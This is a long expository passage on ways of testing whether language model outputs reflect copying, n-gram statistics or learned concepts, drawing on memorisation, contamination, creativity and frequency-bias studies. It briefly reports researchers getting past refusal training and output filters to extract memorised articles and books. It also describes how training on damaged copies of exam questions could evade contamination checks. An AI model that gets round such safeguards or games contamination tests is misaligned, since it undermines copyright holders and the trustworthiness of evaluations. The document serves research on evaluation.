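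The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the share of unmatched words over a range of minimum match lengths. At minimum length L, a word is unmatched if it is not part of any matching stretch of L or more words. For "the dog ate the hen", the share is 0 at L = 3, 0.2 at L = 4 (only "hen" lies outside the four-word match) and 1 at L = 5. The same text scores 0.1 over lengths 3 to 4 and 0.4 over lengths 3 to 5, so the score depends heavily on the chosen range.

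The same problem occurs with real texts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, report that widening the range from 5–7 to 5–11 can change the difference between two cases by a factor of two. In their tests, the index averaged 0.72 for human stories and 0.53 for machine stories, but 0.76 for unconventional solutions to practical problems and 0.75 for conventional ones. They had labelled all the human stories creative and all the machine stories uncreative, so the index may have detected who wrote the stories rather than how creative they were.

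A score for new wording is even less useful as a measure of creativity if most new wording is poor. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely. Half the passages came from The New Yorker and half from two OLMo models, and a smaller follow-up used GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 annotations, judging whether marked expressions made sense by themselves, fitted their context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The researchers measured n-gram novelty by how improbable an expression was, given counts from the OLMo training data.

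About 91% of the judgements on the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty did not rate them creative. However, the writers rated only 7% of all the marked expressions as original. The odds of a creative rating roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in novelty, but a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human story. In the OLMo passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but there was no such effect in the human passages.

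A high share of new n-grams counts against long-range copying, but it doesn't support the concept account over the recombination claim. A program that picked words at random would also produce almost entirely new n-grams.

### Chance matches and hidden sources

Short matches often arise by chance. If words occurred independently, a phrase would be expected to occur as many times as the size of the corpus multiplied by the product of its word frequencies. With the invented frequencies above, "ate the hen" would be expected 4.6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 23 times in a corpus as large as OLMo's, even if nobody had ever written about a fox eating a hen. Real words go together in regular ways, so a natural phrase will usually occur more often than this. A model also has to retain some phrases to write at all, because fluency in any language requires memorising short snippets (Aerni, Rando and colleagues,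 2025, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*).

A true statement can match the training text without having been copied from it. OLMoTrace found OLMo's sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World Fair in the training data, but a writer who knew the fact could easily have chosen the same words. A forty-word match that includes an unusual name and a spelling mistake is much harder to explain without copying.

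Exact search also misses some real sources. If a model paraphrases a paragraph, translates it or changes every name in it, the longest match may shrink to a few words. This is easy to test with computer code, because renaming a variable throughout a program changes the text but not what the program does.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from real programs and searched a collection of 100,000 programs for the source of each fragment. Before searching, they altered fragments by giving every word of more than three letters that occurred more than twice a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string throughout the fragment. They scored each search method by mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if it lists the true source first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so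 on, and the method's score is the average over all searches, as a percentage.

OLMoTrace scored 39.2% on altered fragments of 30 tokens, 44.3% on those of 60 tokens and 67.3% on those of 480. Gurioli and colleagues' system scored 68.9%, 89.6% and 99.3% at the same lengths. It first uses a neural network to pick the 100 programs most similar to the fragment, then ranks them by how many "fingerprints" (numbers computed from overlapping five-character strings) they share with it. Renaming one variable splits a long exact match in two but leaves most of the fingerprints unchanged.

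The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because OLMoTrace's scores come only from fragments with renamed variables, while the new system's seem to come from a mixture in which half the fragments were unaltered. This probably doesn't explain the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since the new system's average score fell by only four points when the chance of renaming rose from 10% to 60%. On fragments of seven tokens, OLMoTrace did better, 26.1% against 10.5%, because a piece that short rarely contains a renamed variable. All the fragments came from existing programs, so the experiment shows how well each method recovers a known source. It doesn't show how often models copy code and rename the variables.

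Gurioli and colleagues deliberately left out looser resemblances, such as code that does the same job with different statements. They argue that such a fragment may be a transformation of one source or a generalisation over many, and that no single source is the right answer. These are the kinds of cases the template account describes. A better search engine wouldn't settle which account is correct, because a template learned from a thousand programs will resemble all of them to some degree.

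### Asking a model to continue a known text

A tester without the training corpus can run a completion test by giving the model the beginning of a text and checking whether it produces the rest. The New York Times used this test in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in December 2023. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, the newspaper submitted a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced substantial parts of articles when given their opening sentences.

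When a model reproduces a text exactly, this is stronger evidence that the text was in its training data if the text is hard to predict. Suppose a model that had not been trained on an article would give each correct next token a probability of 0.3 on average. Its chance of getting 25 in a row would be about 0.3²⁵, or less than one in a trillion. For a list that counts upwards, the probability of each token may be 0.99, and the chance of 25 correct tokens is then 78%, so completing the list is almost no evidence that it was in the training data.

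In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (ICML 2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether a model can complete a text exactly without having that text in its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

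A text usually counts as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram of a chosen length with that data. With the length set at 50 tokens, the deleted sequences no longer counted, but the models could complete them. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for texts similar to a small random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of every sequence in the sample, differing perhaps in a few characters. They then applied a much stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. About 1% of the sequences survived this filter, and they were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no completion that required anything more inventive than continuing such patterns.

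The paper's results mostly support the copying account, though its title might suggest the opposite. The models had been trained on slightly different versions of the texts they reproduced, and the remaining cases look like templates. The n-gram definition of belonging to the training data failed. The models were much smaller than current commercial ones, so the result doesn't establish that a larger model would also need near-copies.

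*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the deletion experiment with a one-billion-weight OLMo model, found that the memorised documents included many software licences and other boilerplate. If a model completes a licence, we can infer that the training data contained the licence somewhere, but not which of the thousands of documents carrying it the model was trained on.

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After further training on only the damaged copies, models could often complete the original text. Even a model with half a billion weights did so from copies with half the tokens replaced.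 Cutting the text into short pieces worked much less well. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on damaged copies of exam questions and accurately report that the training data had no n-gram overlap with the exam.

Completion is still useful evidence when nobody has tried to defeat the test. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a set of slides on the paper, Liu (2025) describes it as strong evidence that a text was in the training data, provided that near-copies count as included.

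### A baseline for lucky guesses

A tester still needs to know how often a model would complete such texts without having memorised them. The tester can estimate this by running the same test on similar texts that appeared after the model's training ended. If a model completed 12% of a newspaper's phrases from before that date and 9% of comparable phrases from after it (the figures are invented), memory of the older articles would account for about 3 percentage points. A tester who used only the older articles would have attributed the whole 12% to copying.

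Veerbeek, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization or Lucky Guesses*, used a baseline of this kind for Dutch news. They gave GPT-4 and Google's mT5 excerpts from thousands of articles in mC4, a large public collection of multilingual web text. Small news outlets have trouble showing that a model memorised their work, because their articles appear on few sites and the model is unlikely to reproduce one in full. The researchers therefore focused on short sequences, including standard phrases that editors attach to many articles. They analysed the completions with a survival model, which estimates the time until an event occurs. For a completion, the natural event is the first departure from the original wording.

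Both models were significantly more likely to complete phrases that were repeated and specific to one publication. This is good evidence that text from that publication was in the training data. It is weaker evidence about any particular article, because the same phrase can appear in many articles, just as the same licence can appear in many documents. A newspaper may also keep using a standard phrase after the model's training ends. The model can then complete the phrase in new articles from memory, which makes the baseline too high and hides some of the copying.

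A failed completion proves much less than a successful one, because the model may have memorised the text but been prevented from reproducing it. Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* that GPT and Claude models had refusal training and output filters to stop them reproducing memorised news articles, but a simple prompt template got past the refusals. heise's *Autocomplete* reports that in later work with whole books, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four of them almost word for word, but only after researchers at Stanford got round its safeguards.

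### Searching a substitute corpus

The other option with a closed model is to search a public corpus, such as a web crawl, instead of the real training data. A match shows that somebody published the words, and that the developer could have collected them if they appeared before training ended, but it doesn't show that the developer did. The page may even be newer than the model and quote its output.

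Such a search is still a good way to find test questions that may have been in a model's training data. Xu and colleagues looked for the test sets of 24 benchmarks in three large collections of web text. They divided each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in the collection. They found considerable overlap for twelve benchmarks, with up to 40% for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. For tests like SQuAD, they searched for the passage the model has to read. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so finding one on the web doesn't mean that the question and answer are there too. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, most of the questions they found appeared with the correct answer, which is a more serious problem when interpreting a high score.

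If a search of a substitute corpus finds nothing, the tester can't conclude that the output is new. Developers also train on material that no public crawl contains, such as licensed books, text written by other models and the conversations used in post-training. Saakyan and colleagues restricted their main analysis to OLMo because they could measure n-gram novelty accurately only for models with a known corpus.

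The choice of corpus may reverse a result. In their 2024 work on the Creativity Index, Lu and colleagues used a large collection of web text and found that training on human ratings made models' wording less original. Padmakumar and colleagues searched OLMo's own training data and found that post-training made its wording more original. They suggest that the different corpora could explain the disagreement, although they compared only one pair of models.

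Evidence of copying is stronger when search and completion agree. Suppose a closed model's answer contains a forty-word passage, and a search finds it on a web page published before the model's training ended. The tester can open a new conversation, give the model the first ten words and check whether it produces the other thirty. If it does so repeatedly, but fails with similar passages published after training, copying is by far the best explanation. If the model can't continue the passage, the tester should try other prompts and check for refusals before ruling out copying. If an answer matches nothing longer than a few words, the tester can next test the word-statistics account by using n-gram counts to predict what the model will answer.

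## Testing whether word counts predict the model's answers

If the word-statistics account is right, someone who has only the counts should be able to predict what a model will write. To check this, a tester picks a few statistics, such as how common each possible answer is, and fits a formula that best predicts the model's choices from them on one set of questions. The tester then applies the same formula to new questions. Accurate predictions support the account. Choices that the formula fails to predict need another explanation, which could be noise, a statistic the tester left out, or a template or concept.

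### Forecasting ordinary text

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), an early study, compared a model's predictions with those of rules based only on n-gram counts. Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and counted n-grams in the same stories. Each rule takes the last few tokens of the text and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule uses the counts of what followed those exact words, and another uses the counts of what followed "the", any word, and "dog". Looking back up to seven tokens gives 378 distinct rules. The best rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time on the stories, and 68% of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

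But "best" meant the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's in that context, so Nguyen needed the model's output to choose it. If some rules predict "slept", others "ran" and others "barked", one of them will probably match whatever the model does. So he calls his result a description rather than an explanation, which would have to predict when each rule applies. He did find one clue about when rules apply. When five models trained on the same stories in different orders gave nearly the same probabilities, an n-gram rule usually described those probabilities well, even if the context was rare.

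Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided choosing a rule for each word by fitting one formula to all words. They studied 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The models included Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The test words came from web sentences that did not occur in the models' training data. For each word, the researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and tried to predict that number from three others:

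- the word's frequency, meaning the log of its share of all the words in the corpus;
- its 5-gram log probability, which comes from the same kind of division as in "the best pet is a", with shorter sequences filling the gaps;
- its similarity to its context. A simpler program, fastText, gives every word a list of numbers such that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The measure compares the word's list with the average list of the words around it.

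The formula is a linear regression:

predicted log P = a + b₁ × frequency + b₂ × 5-gram + b₃ × similarity

For each checkpoint, the software finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that make the squared errors as small as possible. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Suppose a model gives three words log probabilities of −2, −6 and −10. Their average is −6, so the bottom sum is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. If the formula predicts −3, −6 and −9, the top sum is 2 and R² is 0.94. If it predicts −6, −6 and −10, the top sum is 16 and R² is 0.5. An R² of 0.5 is therefore compatible with very large errors, since here the formula is exactly right about two words but underestimates the first word's probability by a factor of about 55.

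According to the paper's abstract, the three predictors explain up to 98% of the variance. This figure comes from a short period early in training, not from the finished models. R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, when plain frequency had its strongest effect. It then dropped sharply as the effect of frequency weakened and the effect of the 5-grams grew, and later levelled off. It fell furthest in the largest models, but after the first steps of training it never went below 0.5 in any of them. These changes happened in the same order in all three designs. Results on a separate set of words were almost identical, so the formula had not merely adapted to the words used to fit it.

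Three crude predictors explain half the variance, which is a real success for the word-statistics account. But some of that success comes from English itself, because anyone who predicts English well, including a person who understands every word, will give "the" a higher probability than "carburettor" in most sentences. Running the same regression on people's guesses about the next word would show how much of the R² is specific to language models.

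An average over ordinary words can also hide the cases that matter most. A model could follow the counts on a thousand routine words and depart from them on the one word that answers a question, such as "hide" in the altered proverb. Consistent with this, Michaelov and colleagues found that the largest models were already doing better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the period when the three predictors' fit declined most. This suggests that the largest models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

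The results cover models of up to 12 billion weights, sequences of up to five words, and ordinary web text. Longer sequences might raise the R². These figures don't show how well counts would predict a much larger model after post-training, or any model's answers to difficult questions.

### France or Brazil

A sharper test uses questions on which the counts favour the wrong answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang et al., 2026) tests models on comparisons, such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. The training corpus of the OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil is larger, at 8.51 million square kilometres to France's roughly 552,000. A model that picks the name it has seen more often will answer "France", and one that has learned the countries' sizes will answer "Brazil".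 A model might also pick whichever country the question names first or last.

Chan and colleagues turned these possibilities into three features. With France named first, and logarithms to base 10, the first two are:

- frequency: F = log(211.5 / 67.3) ≈ 0.50, which is positive because the corpus mentions France more often;
- value: V = log(0.552 / 8.51) ≈ −1.19, which is negative because France is smaller.

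The third is position, a constant b that is the same for every question. A logistic regression combines them into the probability that the model picks the first-named country:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w_F × F + w_V × V)))

The weights w_F and w_V measure how strongly the model's choices follow frequency and true size. The table shows the formula's results for three invented models, each using only one of the features.

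| Choices follow | b | w_F | w_V | P(France), France named first | P(France), Brazil named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Position | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| True size | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With France named first, the frequency model and the position model give the same answer. They differ only when the names are swapped, so Chan and colleagues asked every question in both orders. They fitted the regression to a model's answers about many pairs, then removed one feature at a time and refitted it. In an invented example, if the full regression predicts 90% of a model's choices and the version without frequency predicts 82%, frequency has a "drop-one accuracy" of 8 points. The feature with the largest drop best accounts for the model's behaviour at that stage of training.

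The researchers first trained small models, with 163 million weights, on OLMo-2's corpus plus artificial sentences that state the answers to such comparisons. The run that showed all three of the following stages had artificial sentences as 0.1% of its training text. At the beginning, frequency best predicted the model's choices. Then the model mostly picked a country according to where the question named it. Finally, at about training step 2,500, its choices began to follow true size.

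### Changing the counts

These models were small enough to train many times, so Chan and colleagues could change the data and see whether the phases changed too. They first varied the share of artificial sentences, using 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The frequency phase looked almost the same each time, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The models trained with 0% or 0.01% never got past the position phase, while those trained with 1% skipped it and went from frequency to true size.

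The researchers then changed how often the training text mentioned each country. In natural text, a few names account for most of the mentions, a pattern called a Zipfian distribution. OLMo-2's corpus mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In the ordinary version of the small training set, the most common country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. The researchers reduced this ratio to 11 by choosing different documents and evening out the country mentions in the artificial sentences. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and true size began to predict the choices earlier and more strongly than in any other version.

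This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the counts and the models' behaviour changed with them. But evening out the country counts meant leaving out pages about American politics and adding pages about topics such as Madagascar's fruit, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this change of subject matter could have had its own effects. The result also varied slightly with the task. When the models compared people's years of birth, evening out the artificial sentences mattered more than evening out the natural text.

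The third phase is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues call it the "correct algorithm", by which they mean that the model retrieves both areas and compares them. The regression shows that the choices track true size. To check that the small models had not just memorised the answers, the researchers kept a fifth of the country pairs out of the artificial sentences, and true size predicted the choices on those pairs about as well. But Brazil is the larger country in most of its comparisons, and Luxembourg in hardly any. A model that had learned only how often each name is the larger one, which is a word statistic, would also get most of the unseen pairs right. The experiment therefore rules out a list of memorised pairs but doesn't establish that the model compares two areas.

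### The same test on larger models

Chan and colleagues ran the same regression on checkpoints of four OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text with no artificial sentences added. Accuracy in the table is for comparing countries by area, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy at first public checkpoint | Accuracy at end of main pretraining | When true size began to predict choices |
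|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59.8% | 60.9% | never |
| 7 billion | 65.1% | 64.7% | never |
| 13 billion | 66.7% | 74.4% | after about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 56.4% | 84.5% | after about 400 billion tokens |

All four models showed a short frequency phase followed by a position phase. The two smaller ones stayed in the position phase and never learned the task.

A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in how the 13-billion-parameter model chose between countries. It scored 66.7% at its first checkpoint, when its choices still followed frequency, and 68.2% after a trillion tokens, when true size was beginning to predict them. The scores are nearly equal because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation between the logarithms of size and mentions is 0.62), so picking the more frequently mentioned country is often right.

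Reversing the question removes this advantage. A model that picks the more familiar country when asked for the *smaller* one will usually be wrong. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, including films by box office and universities by endowment, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. Partial knowledge of the right answers does not easily explain this. Later in training, the model skipped some phases on some tasks, but the phases that appeared mostly kept the same order.

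### Finished models and facts they can state

Chan and colleagues studied models during pretraining. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on ten fully trained models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They asked the models to compare pairs of items on ten attributes, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two peppers is hotter. They also asked for each number separately, such as the length of each river, to see whether a model could have answered the comparison correctly from its own figures.

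Ranking the items by the models' own numbers gave consistently better results than the models' direct answers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced more accurate numbers than some much larger models, yet did worse on the comparisons. The method makes the numbers look somewhat more accurate than they were, because if a model gave several figures in one reply, the software kept the one closest to the truth.

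Lehmann and colleagues then looked for what drove the direct answers. They measured popularity from page-view statistics, and association by how similarly a name and words such as "longest" are used. They built a set of questions in which the correct item was the more popular one exactly half the time, came first half the time, and was the one favoured by the association half the time. The model's own numbers were also right half the time. All sixteen combinations of these conditions were equally common, so the effect of each cue could be measured separately.

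For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect. Order had the largest effect of the three surface cues, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. Popularity gave ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and association about 1.05 to 1.15, and both effects persisted in the larger models. The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models.

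A regression that used only the three surface cues predicted 59% to 70% of each model's choices on average, where guessing would give 50%. For the smallest models, this beat predicting the choices from the model's own numbers, but for larger models the numbers usually did better. Part of the regression's success comes from the order in which the rivers are named, and a habit of picking the first one doesn't reflect word counts in the training text. Only the part that comes from popularity and association supports the word-statistics account.

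The larger models also relied on their numbers more when those numbers were far apart or more accurate, while the smallest models' reliance barely changed. Lehmann and colleagues describe this as choosing between strategies. The data would also fit a simpler mechanism in which both kinds of information influence every answer and a big difference in length outweighs a small difference in fame.

The Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the two larger models. The written reasoning is weak evidence of why this happened, because in many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce figures to support it.

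### Grammar with rare words

A model has to learn facts about rivers from its training text, so it is unsurprising that exposure matters. Grammar allows a different test, because a rule such as "*these* takes a plural" should apply even to very rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt an existing test made of sentence pairs, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", using words of different frequencies in all 67 of its constructions. The common words occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, and the rarest 16 to 160 times. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

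Sentences with rarer words got much lower probabilities, as any account would predict, but the models preferred the grammatical sentence almost as often. The accuracy of seven base models fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common words to the rarest. White and Arase also looked up related pairs of words from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 17.7% to 86.3%, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

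These results count against the version of the word-statistics account in which models rely on particular words having appeared together in training. They don't rule out every short-range statistic. A model could learn that "these" often comes before a word ending in "s", which would be enough for it to prefer "these dealerships" to "this dealerships" however rare the noun is. The template account predicts the same result.

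The loss was small on average but large in some cases. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" can't, which the verb's ending doesn't show. When the researchers asked models directly whether sentences of this type were acceptable, accuracy was 15 points lower for rare verbs than for common ones. When a visible ending was enough to determine the answer, models did about as well with rare words as with common ones, or better.

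Three native speakers who judged 720 of the pairs had similar trouble. On constructions where the models' accuracy fell, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they said "cannot decide" about twice as often, usually because they didn't know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these constructions shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Dependence on exposure is therefore a poor way to distinguish a model that recombines associations from a speaker with a limited vocabulary.

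### What a frequency effect can mean

A model can do worse on rare items even if it doesn't answer by word frequency. If it retrieves the lengths of two rivers and compares them, it will still make more mistakes on obscure rivers, because it has had fewer chances to learn their lengths. The direction of the errors helps to separate these explanations. Poor knowledge should produce mistakes in both directions, while a habit of picking the familiar name should produce mistakes mostly in favour of the familiar river.

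How often the more popular item is the correct answer also varies by subject. In Lehmann and colleagues' data, the more popular item was the larger one in 68% of country pairs, 50% of building pairs and only 24% of chemical element pairs. The figure for elements is low because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the popular ones. A tester who used only countries would overestimate how well popularity explains correct answers, and one who used only elements might miss a popularity effect behind many of the errors.

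Even a real frequency bias doesn't rule out a correct procedure. In Chan and colleagues' small models, true size had become a strong predictor by late in training, but the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. The regression formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are 3 for true size and 1 for frequency, both invented for this example, with no position bias. The model then picks France over Brazil only about 4% of the time. Now suppose one country is 10% larger than another and has a tenth as many mentions. The size term is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, the frequency term is −1, and the model picks the larger country only 29% of the time. So the same model that is almost always right about France and Brazil is usually wrong when the sizes are close and the smaller country is mentioned far more often.

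Ciphers provide a real case. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter how likely the hidden message is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would nonetheless decode likely messages more accurately, because they learned by predicting likely text, and reported substantial effects of this kind. The effect persisted in o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages correctly and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones.

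The drop from 92% to 47% is strong evidence that the probability of the answer matters. The 47% is just as informative, because a model that guessed from word counts would almost never get an improbable message right. The counts would favour other sentences. o1 was almost certainly doing some decoding, and it made more mistakes when a mistake led towards a likelier sentence, as people do when they read a smudged letter.

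*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes another advantage of ciphers. A shift's difficulty is largely independent of how often it appears online. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials. A tester can compare shifts of 12 and 13, which need almost the same amount of work. If the model does much better with 13, the likely reason is its familiarity with that cipher.

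### A version for closed models

Someone testing a closed model can't count words in its training data, but public word counts are a reasonable substitute. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared the two kinds of count for Pythia, a family of models with published training data. They took about 15,000 words used metaphorically and correlated each word's frequency with how improbable the models found it in its sentence. The correlation varied with model size, reaching 0.61 with counts from the training data and 0.57 with estimates from wordfreq, a free software library. Michaelov and colleagues found that counts from a corpus their models had not been trained on gave nearly the same regression results. Both studies mostly concern ordinary words, and public counts are probably less reliable for obscure names.

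Lehmann and colleagues' method needs only page views and text answers, so it works on any chatbot. The tester chooses a few hundred pairs of rivers, many of them close in length, because a strong model may get all the easy ones right and leave no errors to explain. The more popular river should be the correct answer in half the questions, and it should be listed first in half of those questions and half of the rest. The tester should ask for the shorter river in some questions. Names with several meanings cause trouble because a count for "Jordan" includes a country and many people as well as the river. The tester should turn web search off and, if the product allows it, run the whole set both with and without reasoning.

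Suppose the model gets these (invented) results on 400 questions, with 100 in each cell:

| | Correct river named first | Correct river named second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct river is the more popular | 97% | 95% |
| Correct river is the less popular | 90% | 86% |

Accuracy is 96% when the more popular river is the longer one and 88% when it is the shorter one, so popularity probably has some effect. But always predicting that the model would choose the more popular river would be right for only 54% of the questions (96% of the first row and 12% of the second), while always predicting the longer river would be right for 92%. Popularity explains some of the mistakes but very little of the model's behaviour overall. If accuracy had instead been 90% in the first row and 20% in the second, predictions based on popularity would have been right for 85% of the questions and predictions based on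 length for only 55%. That result would have been good evidence for the word-statistics account on this task.

The tester should then ask for each river's length in separate conversations. If the model gives the right lengths but picks the shorter, more famous river, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake. If it gives the wrong lengths and picks the river that they make longer, popularity may have played no part in that answer.

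## Giving instructions whose correct answer is statistically unlikely

Rivers and countries appear throughout the training text, so it is hard to tell how much a model's answers about them depend on exposure. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing a language, describing its rules in English and asking the model to use it. The correct answers are then statistically unlikely, because their letter sequences hardly occur in any corpus, and a model that relies on familiar sequences should fail.

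*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a preprint by Julia Witte Zimmerman, Calla Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont, reports tests of this kind. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a post-trained OLMo-2 with 32 billion weights, the base model Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The preprint's table of model characteristics lists the older GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o, so it is unclear which of the two they tested. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

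For each rule, the researchers collected 50 independent outputs in each setting. They wrote three versions of most prompts and assigned them at random, so that no result would depend on one choice of words. They developed the rules by testing them on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, looking for tasks that models would sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The models' success rates therefore can't be generalised to invented languages as a whole, and the researchers mainly want to show that the behaviour exists. The preprint is the first of two planned parts and covers seven of the 17 sets of prompts.

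The three families of tasks are stories made of rare letter pairs, English with an extra verb in every clause, and translation between invented languages. To roughly measure how unusual the correct answers are, the researchers ran sample answers through 13 tokenizers, which split text into tokens and use more of them for unusual strings. The answer in a language of digits needed 2.9 times as many tokens per character as an ordinary English story, the rare-pair story 2.6 times, and the English with extra verbs only 1.1 times.

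### Using letter pairs and merely mentioning them

The story test has three conditions. In the baseline condition, the researchers ask for a short English story. In the use condition, they list about 65 letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and QT, explain that words in a new language are made from them, and ask for a story in that language. In the mention condition, they give the same list and explanation but ask for a story in English.

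An output's score is the share of its letter pairs that are on the list. For example, the word VFPX contains three pairs (VF, FP and PX), two of which are on the list, so it scores 0.67. An output that follows the rule perfectly can score well below 1 if its words join several listed pairs.

The table gives the median score over 50 outputs. For the first three rows, the researchers removed material around the story, such as repetitions of the prompt, before scoring. The last two rows are for whole outputs.

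| Setting | Baseline | Mention | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, thinking | 0 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0 | 0.042 | 0.396 |
| Llama (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The mention condition measures how often a model produces the rare letter pairs just because they are listed in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt, so without this condition GPT-4o's rise from 0 to 0.57 would be ambiguous. Given the list alone, GPT-4o produced a rare pair in about one position in 500, compared with more than half of all positions when it was instructed to use the pairs. All 50 of its outputs in the use condition scored higher than all 50 in the mention condition. The list alone had some effect in every model.

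Llama's scores did not reliably differ between the two conditions. A random output from the use condition scored higher than a random output from the mention condition about 57% of the time (counting ties as half), which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. A few of its outputs in the use condition consisted largely of rare pairs, but so did at least one in the mention condition.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that exposure to the list can't explain the stories, and their figures support this for the four post-trained settings. But the prompts also differ in their last few words. The mention prompt ends with "in English", and the use prompt ends with a request to write in this language as if the model spoke it. In training text, English usually follows a request for something in English. A model could therefore get the right result in both conditions by writing ordinary English after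 "in English" and copying from the list otherwise. Even the word-statistics account with a five-word window can explain the ordinary English, because "in English" comes immediately before the output.

A model could also produce the stories just by copying pairs from the list. The researchers' own sample of a correct answer begins "XJ QV ZJ QP ZD FV QE", a series of pairs taken whole from the list, and nobody can check whether it tells a story.

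Two more controls would help. A tester could describe two languages, K and M, give each its own list of pairs, and ask for a story in one of them. The prompts for K and M would differ by a single letter, and the model would have to track which list belongs to which name to copy from the right one. The tester could also describe a language whose words must *avoid* the listed pairs. A model that copies the pairs whenever it is asked for a new language would fail this second test.

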